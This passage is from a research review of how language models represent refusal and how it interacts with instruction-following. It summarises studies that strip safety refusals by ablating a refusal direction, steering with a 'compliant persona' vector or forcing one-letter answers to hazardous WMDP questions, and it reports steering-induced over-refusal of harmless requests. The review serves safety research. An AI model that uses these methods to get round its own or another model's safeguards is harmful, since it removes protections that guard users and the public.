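(c + s₁) · (c + s₂) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

which is in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues observed. Steering along either direction adds the same amount of the core, so both cause refusals. But ablating c + s₁ from an activation equal to c + s₂ removes only half of the core, which may leave enough to cause a refusal. Ablating the average of all 11 directions removes the core completely.

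Consistent with this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a small set of features common to all kinds of refusal and a long tail of specialised ones. However, on a common pool of test prompts, ablating the main safety direction removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals and 14.1% of Llama's. That is hard to reconcile with a near-complete loss of safety refusals, unless few prompts in the pool concerned safety.

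*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 matched sets of four prompts. At every layer, the activations for the two kinds of refusal were less similar to each other than the activations for the matching control prompts were. This rules out the prompts' shared templates as the source of the difference.

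These results matter for instruction-following because declining is sometimes the right response to an instruction, such as when a model asks for a missing document before summarising it. If removing safety refusals leaves many of these other refusals in place, the model still won't attempt every request. But Joad and colleagues didn't test whether their modified models could still meet constraints such as word limits.

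### Refusal before chat training

Some of these mechanisms exist before post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests in prompts that labeled a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

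In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base and chat models seem to use the same refusal direction. Ablating it almost eliminated the base models' refusals, and adding it made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Both interventions worked whether the direction came from the base or chat model, so chat training probably strengthened an existing mechanism.

The base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts in their training data, so Kissane and colleagues also tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predate ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but ablation did not stop these refusals. They were short and blunt, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Chat training may have changed the refusal mechanism more in this model, although LLaMA 1 was also generally less capable.

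Commenters on the post pointed out that developers now filter pretraining data and sometimes add examples of instruction-following. One commenter tested Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset, and found that it refused 13% of harmful requests. With a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation) describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though some refusals were claims that it couldn't understand or do the task. Ordinary text may therefore teach a model that an assistant sometimes declines. If a model also learns to follow instructions by predicting what an assistant would do, the two behaviours have a common origin, but they need not share a mechanism in the finished model.

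Galichin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to test whether chat training creates new features or uses existing ones differently. The autoencoders they trained on six base models could also reconstruct the chat models' activations, with only a moderate loss of accuracy. When the base and chat models had very different activations for the same token, different features from the same dictionary were active, which they call feature drift.

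They then tested refusal in Gemma 2 2B by approximating the refusal direction with a combination of the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the chat model. Ablating this approximation reduced the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, as did ablating the refusal direction itself. Ablating an approximation built from the 64 features that responded most to harm in the base model reduced the share only to about 70%. The two sets had five features in common, so chat training seems to have repurposed existing features that previously responded to other things.

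Galichin and colleagues describe refusal as absent from base models, which conflicts with the 48% that Kissane and colleagues measured. The prompts may explain the difference, since Galichin and colleagues gave the base model only the instruction and a line break, with no assistant label. Their method also can't rule out new features in the chat model, because a dictionary learned from the base model can only describe the chat model in the base model's terms. Other researchers trained autoencoders on both models at once and found features specific to chat models, including some for apologies.

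### A persona that suppresses refusals

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), Viola Zhong and Qirui Li looked for a link between refusal and a more general willingness to help. They extracted a "compliant persona" direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations under two kinds of system prompt. Some prompts told the model to answer every question directly and in full, and others told it to evade, lecture or refuse. Because some of the prompts explicitly ask for refusals, this direction partly contrasts answering with refusing, as well as one personality with another.

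Adding it at layer 20 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 69.0% to 31.9%. But Llama often failed to comply even when it didn't refuse. Only 42.2% of its responses counted as harmful, and Zhong and Li classed another 56.2% as degenerate, meaning neither a refusal nor harmful, and typically incoherent or off-topic. This category may include some sensible answers, because 25.9% of Qwen's responses fell into it even before steering.

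Zhong and Li argue that the model still computes the refusal signal but that the persona stops it from affecting the answer. Their best evidence is that removing the persona direction at layer 22, two layers after they added it, raised Llama's refusal rate to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this is less informative because it mostly cancels the vector where they added it.

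They also tried adding the refusal direction back. Adding it at layer 14, before the persona vector, left refusals at only 2.6%, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 together raised them to 65.5%. The layer 14 result is hard to interpret because Llama Guard marked 98.1% of the responses as unsafe, but a second judge found almost no harmful information in them. These responses may therefore have been neither refusals nor real attempts to help.

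Among studies of activations, this one comes closest to comparing refusal with a general tendency to follow instructions, and it shows that the two interact. But Zhong and Li barely tested instruction-following. They checked only that the steered models gave coherent answers to 50 harmless questions, such as what the capital of France is.

### The search for an instruction-following direction

In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its response would follow an instruction. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but did little better than chance on new types of instruction. Steering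 along the probes' direction slightly improved instruction-following.

The result suggests that a model has several narrow signals for following instructions, since a probe trained on some types of instruction should have worked on others if there were one general signal. This fits the work of Stolfo and colleagues, who calculated a separate direction for each constraint. *SAIF* (2025) similarly uses sparse autoencoders to look for the features that represent particular instructions. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) still treat it as an open question whether instruction-following is a single process.

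No published study appears to have measured the angle between an instruction-following direction and the refusal direction. Once both directions are available for the same model, this takes only one dot product at each layer, but choosing the directions is harder. Each constraint may have its own instruction-following direction, which would give a separate angle for each. A direction that predicts whether the model will follow an instruction may also differ from one that represents what the user asked for.

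### What an angle can show

Even a precise measurement would not settle whether refusal and instruction-following are entangled in activations. Suppose that a later layer sets the strength of a refusal to

max(0, a − b)

where a is the reading along the refusal direction and b is the reading along a compliance direction. The two directions may be at right angles, so that steering along one doesn't change the reading along the other at that layer. But if a is 3, raising b from 0 to 5 reduces the strength of the refusal from 3 to 0. Removing the compliance direction restores it. The persona direction behaves somewhat like this, with a cosine to the refusal direction of only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen.

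Zhong and Li conclude from these small cosines that the persona vector does not simply cancel the refusal signal. But whether it does also depends on the vector's length. Adding a vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.18 lowers the activation's component along the refusal direction by 1.8, which could be most of the signal or hardly any, depending on how large the signal is.

A small cosine can also be far from chance. Llama's activations have 4,096 entries, and random directions in that many dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.016 (1/√4096) of zero. A cosine of −0.18 is more than ten times as far from zero. Two estimates of the same direction can also differ because they come from different prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) recalculated refusal directions from resampled prompts. The cosines between the estimates were mostly above 0.9 but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8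 in some layers of Qwen3 8B. A cosine of 0.7 between an instruction direction and a refusal direction in those layers would therefore mean almost complete overlap.

The choice of prompts can also make concepts appear separate. An earlier analysis for *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions, which seemed to show that refusal depends on something other than harm. The claim was dropped after the test set turned out to contain many harmless requests that the model refused because of alarming words. An instruction-following direction calculated from prompts that the model sometimes refuses would have the same problem.

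Intermediate cosines are just as ambiguous. Joad and colleagues describe refusal directions with cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as distinct. But Galichin and colleagues' approximation of the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true direction, and ablating the approximation removed refusals just as well. Testing whether two directions have the same function requires changing each one and measuring the effects on behaviour.

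Interventions have limits too. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* describes steering two almost perpendicular directions separately, one for each of two categories of harm, but cautions that it has not shown that they have different causes. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction can also affect directions perpendicular to it. Joad and colleagues cite work on refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed, so if ablating a direction has no effect, another part of the model may have taken over its role.

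## What happens when an instruction competes with a refusal in one prompt?

Researchers can also study how refusal and instruction-following interact by adding an instruction to a harmful request and checking whether the model still refuses. Because the weights stay fixed, any change in the model's behavior must come from its activations.

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (ICML 2026) reports that neutral instructions can make models of various types and sizes refuse harmful requests less often. This is entanglement in behaviour, and it is surprising because a neutral instruction gives the model no reason to treat the request differently.

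Giving a model tools to act outside the conversation has a similar effect. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-32B refused 96.8% of a set of harmful tasks in ordinary conversation. It refused fewer when tools were available, and only 29.5% when the prompt also called for using them. Agentic framing alone left the rate at 96.9%, so extra text in the prompt doesn't explain the drop.

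### Shared machinery or competing signals

One explanation is that the model uses some of the same activations to represent instructions and to produce refusals. An added instruction would then change the refusal signal itself.

The other is that the two signals are separate but compete for the first words of the answer. A model gives every possible next token a score s and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

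P(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose an answer can open in only two ways, with a refusal (score 4) or with help (score 2). The probability of a refusal is then 88%. If an instruction raises the score for help to 7, the probability of a refusal falls to 5%, although the refusal's score is still 4.

If the refusal and instruction-following signals only compete, activation along the refusal direction should remain after the instruction is added, and a strong enough refusal vector should restore refusals. Refusals should also drop most for instructions that dictate how the answer begins. If the two behaviors share mechanisms, the refusal signal should weaken before the model chooses its first word, and even an instruction about the last sentence can reduce refusals. Removing the refusal direction should also make the model worse at following instructions.

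The neutral-instruction study used differences in means to find subspaces (sets of directions) related to refusal, harm and instructions inside one model, Qwen3-1.7B. Across the layers, these subspaces contained both overlapping and separate information about harm and instructions.

A refusal vector calculated from prompts without instructions failed to restore refusals when a neutral instruction was present. This counts against the idea that the instruction and the refusal simply compete, unless the vector was too weak. The study also found evidence that neutral instructions shift the geometry of refusal, so the vector may have pointed in the wrong direction.

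Some vectors related to instructions but not to refusal restored refusals. The representation of instructions therefore affects refusal in Qwen3-1.7B, but the result doesn't show how. Those vectors may have cancelled the added instruction, which would restore refusals under either explanation. The model is also very small, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Questions that demand a one-letter answer

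In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied a stricter kind of instruction. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They made an open-ended version of each question by removing the options and rewording it where necessary. They then put each open-ended question to Llama 3.1 8B ten times and to Qwen3 8B eight times to find out which questions each model tended to refuse.

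The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions of the questions, even for questions they had usually refused in open-ended form. They answered these questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused, so the open-ended refusals did not reflect a lack of knowledge.

Most of the effect came from the instruction to reply with a single letter. When questions that Llama usually refused came with answer options but no such instruction, the probability of "I", the word that opens nearly all its refusals, was about 50%. Adding the instruction cut this to about 5%. Only describing the task as multiple choice left it between 34% and 52%, so the model probably did not refuse less just because it took the question for a harmless exam.

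This experiment measures instruction-following directly, but only for one instruction, which the models nearly always followed. Any refusal, such as "I can't help with that", breaks the format the instruction requires, so some of the conflict between refusing and following the instruction exists by definition.

At layer 11 of Llama, activations for the usually refused questions were also less aligned with the refusal direction in the multiple-choice version, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended version. Harmless control prompts scored about 0.03 and a reference set of harmful requests about 0.34. If the letter instruction had only competed with refusal for the first word of the response, the similarity would not have changed. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the letter instruction from that of the answer options. In Qwen,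 the difference was small and noisy.

Epifantsev and colleagues also used a tuned lens, a method that translates the activation at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In Llama's open-ended answers, the refusal word became gradually more likely from about layer 11. In the multiple-choice answers, the correct letter suddenly became likely between layers 15 and 18, while the refusal word's probability stayed near zero.

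They conclude that the quick choice of a letter suppresses the slower build-up of a refusal. But the refusal reading was already low at layer 11, before the lens detected a choice of letter, and a later layer can't affect an earlier one while the model reads a prompt. Unless the choice begins before the lens can detect it, something else about the multiple-choice prompt must have weakened the refusal signal first.

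There is also some evidence of competition later on. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. When Epifantsev and colleagues removed the output of the ten heads in Llama that most strongly promoted the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and that of the refusal word rose from below 1% to about 5%. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect.

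The probability of refusal could have risen even if the letter heads weren't suppressing refusal inside the model. Probabilities must add up to 1, so weakening the letters makes every other token more likely. The rise was small, but that doesn't rule out strong competition, since the correct letter still had a probability of 65%. In Qwen, the letters were harder to suppress and refusals did not return.

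Removing the refusal direction left Llama's letter choices almost unchanged. So following this instruction, at least, doesn't seem to depend on that direction, which is evidence against refusal and instruction-following using entirely the same mechanism.

### Formats that leave room for a refusal

A model can often follow a format and refuse at the same time. Dai and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* by placing example exchanges earlier in the conversation. Every example answer began with the same fixed words, and the researchers checked whether the model's reply to a new harmful request copied them.

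Llama 3.1 8B copied a neutral opening in 86.9% of its refusals and copied an opening that promised help in 51.5% of its refusals. Competition for the first words doesn't always prevent a refusal, since Llama can use the requested opening and then decline. The one-letter format removes that option, which may be why the same model almost never refused in that format.

Gemma 4 31B behaved differently, copying the helpful opening in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel interpret this as refusal overriding the format. Another possibility is that the two compete, and either one tends to exclude the other.

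Copying a format from examples differs slightly from obeying an instruction. An explicit instruction about how to end the answer would be a better test, because the model could follow it and still open with a refusal. If the instruction still lowered the refusal rate, competition over the first words could not be the whole explanation.

For Llama, the evidence best fits mostly separate signals for format and refusal that interact. Both can appear in the same answer, and removing the refusal direction leaves the format intact. But the weaker refusal reading at layer 11 shows that the prompt can also affect refusal before the model produces its first word. The signals may overlap more in Qwen3-1.7B, since vectors related to instructions could restore its refusals.

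Training can change how strongly general helpfulness affects refusal. Dai and Patel also added harmless exchanges to conversations that already contained examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. In the SFT version of Olmo 3.1 32B, 32 harmless exchanges multiplied the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 1.4, according to their fitted model. The effect disappeared after DPO. In Llama and Gemma, harmless exchanges had the opposite effect and roughly halved the odds. Examples of ordinary helpfulness therefore do not generally make a finished chat model refuse less.

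### Refusals that follow from an instruction

An instruction can also ask for a refusal, in which case the model follows the instruction by refusing. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three models that accept images on 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying pictures. They compared the models' answers with and without an added refusal policy.

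One policy was to refuse if the image contained too little evidence, and another was to refuse any question that should not be answered. These raised the refusal rate by between 18.4 and 45.2 percentage points. A third policy, to refuse only harmful requests, changed it by between −2.3 and +13.2 points. The questions were harmless, so the models mostly responded to the policy's content and not just to the extra text. The third policy did make the smallest model refuse some questions unnecessarily, but few of those refusals cited safety.

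None of the questions had an answer in the image, so the refusal rate under the first policy also measures instruction-following. This rate ranged from 33% to 80%, depending on the model and where the policy appeared. Moving the policy from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in the two InternVL3 models and raised them by about 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL. A model that is able to refuse can therefore fail to do so because it has not followed the policy.

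Some learned refusals depend entirely on an instruction to refuse. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to recognise unanswerable questions. Only half of the training prompts told it to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had apparently learned to admit ignorance only when told to. The zero score could also partly reflect the scoring, if the model expressed doubt in words that didn't count as a refusal.

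Models usually refuse harmful requests without being instructed to, but an instruction can make them refuse more often. Zheng, Yin and colleagues added safety prompts to requests for eight chat models in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024). One prompt cut Orca 2's compliance with harmful requests from 54% to 2%, but it also raised CodeLlama's refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 20%.

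Zheng and colleagues found that the models' activations already separated harmful from harmless requests without a safety prompt, and that adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. Instead, the safety prompt moved the activations for both kinds of request towards refusal. They measured activations at the final layer, just before the model generates its first word, so the shift may show only that words such as "I cannot" had become more likely. Competition between the instruction and refusal would also have this effect.

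### Do instructed refusals use the same mechanism?

Suresh and colleagues calculated a direction from questions that each model refused or answered without any added policy. Adding this direction raised refusals by 1.1 to 15.1 points under every policy they tested, so an internal signal that exists without an instruction can add to the effect of one. But the direction came from questions about missing evidence, so this doesn't show a link with safety refusals, which could rely on different parts of the model.

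Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for that link in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They calculated one direction for each of three kinds of unanswerable question, then extracted the direction the three had most in common. Adding it made the models claim that answerable questions had no answer. Subtracting it made the models stop refusing 72% to 100% of harmful requests, although the researchers had calculated it entirely from harmless questions.

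When Lim and colleagues removed the part of the direction that overlapped with the safety-refusal direction, the effect survived in all three models, although it was weaker in two. This is strong evidence that the two kinds of refusal interact in activations. But the vectors for Llama and Qwen were 65% as long as a typical activation, and the researchers added them at every token. Such a large change could disturb refusal without acting on a shared mechanism. Gemma needed a vector only 5% as long as a typical activation, so its result is harder to explain this way.

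Estimates of the overlap between knowledge-based and safety-based refusal vary widely. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 between the two directions at the layer where they were most similar. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a similarity of 0.19 in Qwen3-4B between the directions that worked best for steering.

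Both studies compared closely matched prompts, but the one with the higher figures kept only prompts that its models refused and control prompts that they answered. Its directions may therefore reflect more of the act of refusing, while those of Itai and colleagues may reflect more of the reason for refusing. Although the overlap was small, subtracting the safety direction still affected other refusals. In one case, Qwen3-4B stopped expressing doubt about a fictional film character and made up an actress who had played her.

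None of these comparisons includes a refusal that only an instruction produced, which might depend on yet another mechanism. For example, a safety system prompt preserved many of Llama 2's refusals even after Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction.

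## Does removing the refusal direction damage instruction-following?

The claim that a chat model can lose its refusals and keep nearly everything else comes largely from Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found one refusal direction in each. They tested each direction by removing it and adding it.

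Ablating the direction (h′ = h − (h · r) r) sharply reduced the models' refusals of 100 harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of responses that a classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the refusal vector while the models answered 100 harmless requests made them refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

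These tests show that the direction is necessary for the models to refuse and that adding it is enough to cause a refusal. They don't show whether the direction also contributes to other behaviours. Finding that out requires testing the ablated models on harmless tasks.

### Side effects on knowledge and reasoning

Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks before and after ablation. The table gives the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family and for Qwen 7B, which had the largest loss on any single test.

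| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | +0.3 | −6.3 | −3.7 |

On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, most of the changes are too small to distinguish from noise. On TruthfulQA, however, accuracy fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. If ablation had no systematic effect, the chance of all 13 falling would be about 1 in 8,000. Models from the same family aren't fully independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

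Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to topics models refuse to discuss. One of its questions is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the ablated model suggested reasons for a cover-up, such as national security.

The ablated model's answer is less truthful but does more of what the prompt asked, so the lower TruthfulQA score is poor evidence of damage to instruction-following. The score may have fallen because the refusal direction also helps a model contradict the user, which is similar to refusing.

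### Why these benchmarks say little about instructions

The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning. Arditi and colleagues ran them without chat templates, following a public leaderboard's practice, so the questions weren't in the usual chat format. Most of these benchmarks only compare the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answer options. The model writes no text, so they can't show whether it would exceed a word limit or produce invalid JSON.

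Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, which does require a written solution. The loss could come from worse arithmetic or from a change in answer format that stopped the scoring program from parsing the answers.

Another reason multiple-choice prompts are a weak test is that ablation has little to remove on them, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. Epifantsev and colleagues found almost no refusal signal in that model when the prompt required a one-letter answer.

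Arditi and colleagues also took one measurement with the chat template in place. They gave each model instructions from Alpaca with reference answers and calculated the loss:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(tokenₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token in the reference answer. Ablation barely changed the loss. The largest increase was 0.037, in Yi 34B, which means each token became about 4% less likely on average.

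Some Alpaca instructions include constraints, such as explaining a machine learning algorithm in one sentence, so this calculation comes closer to measuring instruction-following. But it gives the model the correct answer up to each token, so it only measures how well the model predicts the next token of an answer that obeys the instruction. A model could do that well and still write three sentences when generating its own answer.

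The only direct check of instruction-following is an anecdote. The ablated Llama 3 8B repeated one of its stock refusals word for word when told to. This shows that the model could still follow at least one simple instruction, and that ablation hadn't just blocked the words of a refusal.

### Why ablation may do little on harmless prompts

Ablation may also remove little on harmless prompts in general. Going by the cosine similarities that Epifantsev and colleagues measured at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it would remove a component about 34% as long as the activation on harmful requests, but only 3% as long on harmless ones. Ablating a random direction would typically remove about 1.6%, so ablating the refusal direction at this layer removes only about twice as much on harmless prompts.

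Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found something similar in Olmo 3 7B, where activations vary very little along the refusal direction. Ablating it reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left a measure of moral judgement almost unchanged (0.73 versus 0.75). However, activations that vary little along a direction can still have a large component along it. If that component is −4 on every harmless prompt, setting it to zero moves every activation by 4.

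The damage also depends on the type of edit. Arditi and colleagues tried subtracting the refusal vector instead of ablating the direction. Subtraction stopped refusals about as well but did more harm elsewhere. On Llama 3 8B's own answers to harmless prompts, the loss was 0.195 before any edit, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction.

Subtracting the refusal vector can shift activations on harmless requests more than ablating its direction does. Suppose, for illustration, that the average reading along the refusal direction r is 3 on harmful requests and 0.5 on harmless ones, so the subtracted vector has length 2.5. Ablation moves a harmless reading from 0.5 to 0, while subtraction moves it to −2, far outside the normal range. Fine-tuning the same model on harmful examples also removed its refusals and gave a loss of 0.273. The three methods gave different losses, so at least part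 of the damage comes from the edit itself and not from the absence of refusals.

Another reason the side effects are small is that Arditi and colleagues filtered the candidate directions. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports results for two rejected candidates in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on the harder ARC questions was 52.5% after ablating the selected direction, but 49.6% and 32.8% after ablating the rejected ones. Ablating the rejected directions also left 100% and 55% of refusals in place, compared with 2% for the selected one. So in this case the filter did not hide a trade-off between removing refusals and preserving accuracy, because the directions that did more damage were also worse at removing refusals.

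But the filter checks only the model's prediction for the first token of its answer. A model that ignores a 50-word limit may start the same way as one that follows it.

### IFEval scores and random directions

IFEval scores from before and after the edit would be much better evidence. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports such scores for 42 models edited to reduce refusals, a type of edit commonly called "abliteration". Each model's average score across IFEval and four tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, and no model's IFEval score changed by more than 8 points.

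This is the best evidence so far that instruction-following mostly survives, but 8 points is a generous limit, roughly what preference training added to Tülu 3's IFEval score. The edited models also still refused 31.5% of harmful prompts on average, and some of the edits did not ablate a direction. In a separate control experiment, one version of Gemma 4 31B lost 10.4 points on IFEval, but it also lost 53 points on a programming test, which suggests general damage.

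Young's results confirm that first-token changes are a poor predictor of side effects. Across 56 edited models, the change in first-token predictions barely correlated with the change in benchmark scores (−0.03). The change in predictions over whole answers correlated more strongly (−0.48), so models with larger whole-answer changes tended to lose more capability.

The edits improved one aspect of instruction-following, as refusals of 350 harmless prompts fell significantly in 41 of the 42 models. A benchmark that includes prompts the original model wrongly refused could therefore show a gain after ablation, even if the model became slightly worse at meeting constraints.

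If a model follows instructions less well after its refusal direction is removed, comparing it with the original model can't show whether the loss is related to refusal, because any edit might cause it. One way to check is to ablate a random direction in a separate copy of the model. If IFEval scores fall further when the refusal direction is removed than when the random one is, the refusal direction probably contributes to instruction-following. No published study appears to report IFEval scores for both ablations.

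Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, measured MMLU accuracy after ablating either the refusal direction or a random direction. In six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy stayed within 2.1% of the original in both cases. The refusal direction therefore doesn't seem to matter much for knowledge.

But MMLU scores did not reflect other changes in the same models. Nguyen and colleagues made models begin a harmful answer and then asked whether they had meant to say it. Refusal ablation made the models much worse at distinguishing these forced answers from their own. Random ablation also had some effect in the four smaller models, and in Qwen3 14B it had about as much as refusal ablation. In Gemma 3 12B, the researchers found no clean refusal direction and concluded that their edit had also removed a substantial part of the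 model's harmless behaviour. Its MMLU score still stayed within the 2.1% limit.

Random ablation can also reduce refusals. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that it raised harmful compliance from 22% to 45% in Qwen3 1.7B, but that removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B. The 1.7B model is also the one in which neutral instructions seemed to disturb the refusal signal, so the increase may partly reflect how fragile its refusals are.

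### Llama 2 and the system prompt

In one experiment, Arditi and colleagues tested ablated models on 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt, which gave the model an instruction to follow. The table shows harmful compliance after ablation.

| Model | Without system prompt | With default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% |
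| Llama 2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2% | 78.0% |

The default prompts don't seem to explain the difference between Llama 2 and Qwen. Llama 2's prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's just describes a helpful assistant. But Llama 2's prompt had little effect when Arditi and colleagues gave it to the ablated Qwen models. Qwen 7B still carried out 75.5% of the harmful requests, and Qwen 14B carried out 78.0%.

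They then tried 12 system-prompt conditions on the two 7-billion-parameter models. Compliance averaged 30.0% in Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% in Qwen (5.9 points). They suggest that Llama 2 may simply respond more to system-level instructions.

Llama 2 may have a second way to refuse. Normally, recognising harm would trigger a refusal through the refusal direction. With the system prompt, the model could also decline because it is following an instruction to avoid harmful content. It would still have to recognise harm, which it could do without the refusal direction if harm and refusal have separate representations, as other experiments suggest. If Llama 2 does refuse this way, it can still follow this instruction after the refusal direction is removed. That would be stronger evidence than a stable MMLU score that refusal and instruction-following rely on separate mechanisms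 in the model's activations.

The surviving refusals have other possible explanations. Arditi and colleagues calculated the direction from prompts without a system prompt, and adding one may shift the refusal signal to a slightly different direction. Ablation would then have missed part of the usual mechanism, and no second route would be needed to explain the refusals. The surviving refusals could also depend on other refusal directions, such as those in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Because the score counts only answers with harmful content, some of the apparent refusals may have been vague or useless answers.

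A cleaner test would be a system prompt that tells the model to decline all questions about cooking, because those refusals would have nothing to do with harm. If the model obeyed this rule equally well before and after ablation, it would not need the refusal direction to follow it.

The Qwen results are just as hard to interpret. After ablation, these models broke an explicit rule against harmful content about three times out of four. Ablation could have damaged their instruction-following, but such rules may never have had much effect on them. The original Qwen 7B complied with only 7.0% of the harmful requests under its own minimal prompt, so it already refused most of them without being told to.

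### Larger losses in reasoning models

Ablation seems to do more damage in models that write a chain of thought before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science questions and difficult reasoning puzzles. The ablated models did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by a relative 5% to 30%.

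A fall from 50% to 40% is a relative loss of 20%. In relative terms, Llama 3 70B lost only 0.4% on GSM8K in the original experiments, while Qwen 7B lost 13%. Some of the larger losses may be noise, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and solving 8 instead of 10 is a 20% loss. But scores fell in 10 of 12 comparisons, which suggests a real effect.

Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general capability. But they compared the ablated models only with the originals, so removing a random direction might have caused similar losses. Reasoning models may be more sensitive to any edit because they write much longer outputs. If an edit gives each token a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the answer go wrong, the risk is 2% over a 200-token answer and 39% over a 5,000-token chain of thought.

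On harmful prompts, GPT-OSS-20B normally failed to finish 2.4% of its chains of thought within the token limit. Ablating a direction calculated from the end of the prompt raised this to 39.9%, with some chains turning into endless loops or gibberish. Ablating a direction calculated from the chain of thought raised it only to 4.1%. The benchmark losses came from ablating this second kind of direction, so unfinished answers probably explain only part of them.

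Refusal may also be harder to isolate in reasoning models, because the decision to refuse or comply can form while the model writes. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers for each chain. Answers varied much less once the chain was fixed. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs), two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead consistently to opposite decisions. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually.

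In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the chain of thought from that of the activations. They used steering, not ablation, on the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and tested it on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When they steered the model away from refusal but kept its original chain of thought, it complied with 39% of the requests. Under the same steering, it complied with 70% when it had no chain of thought and 94% when it wrote a new one. When they gave it the new chain without steering, it complied with 48%.

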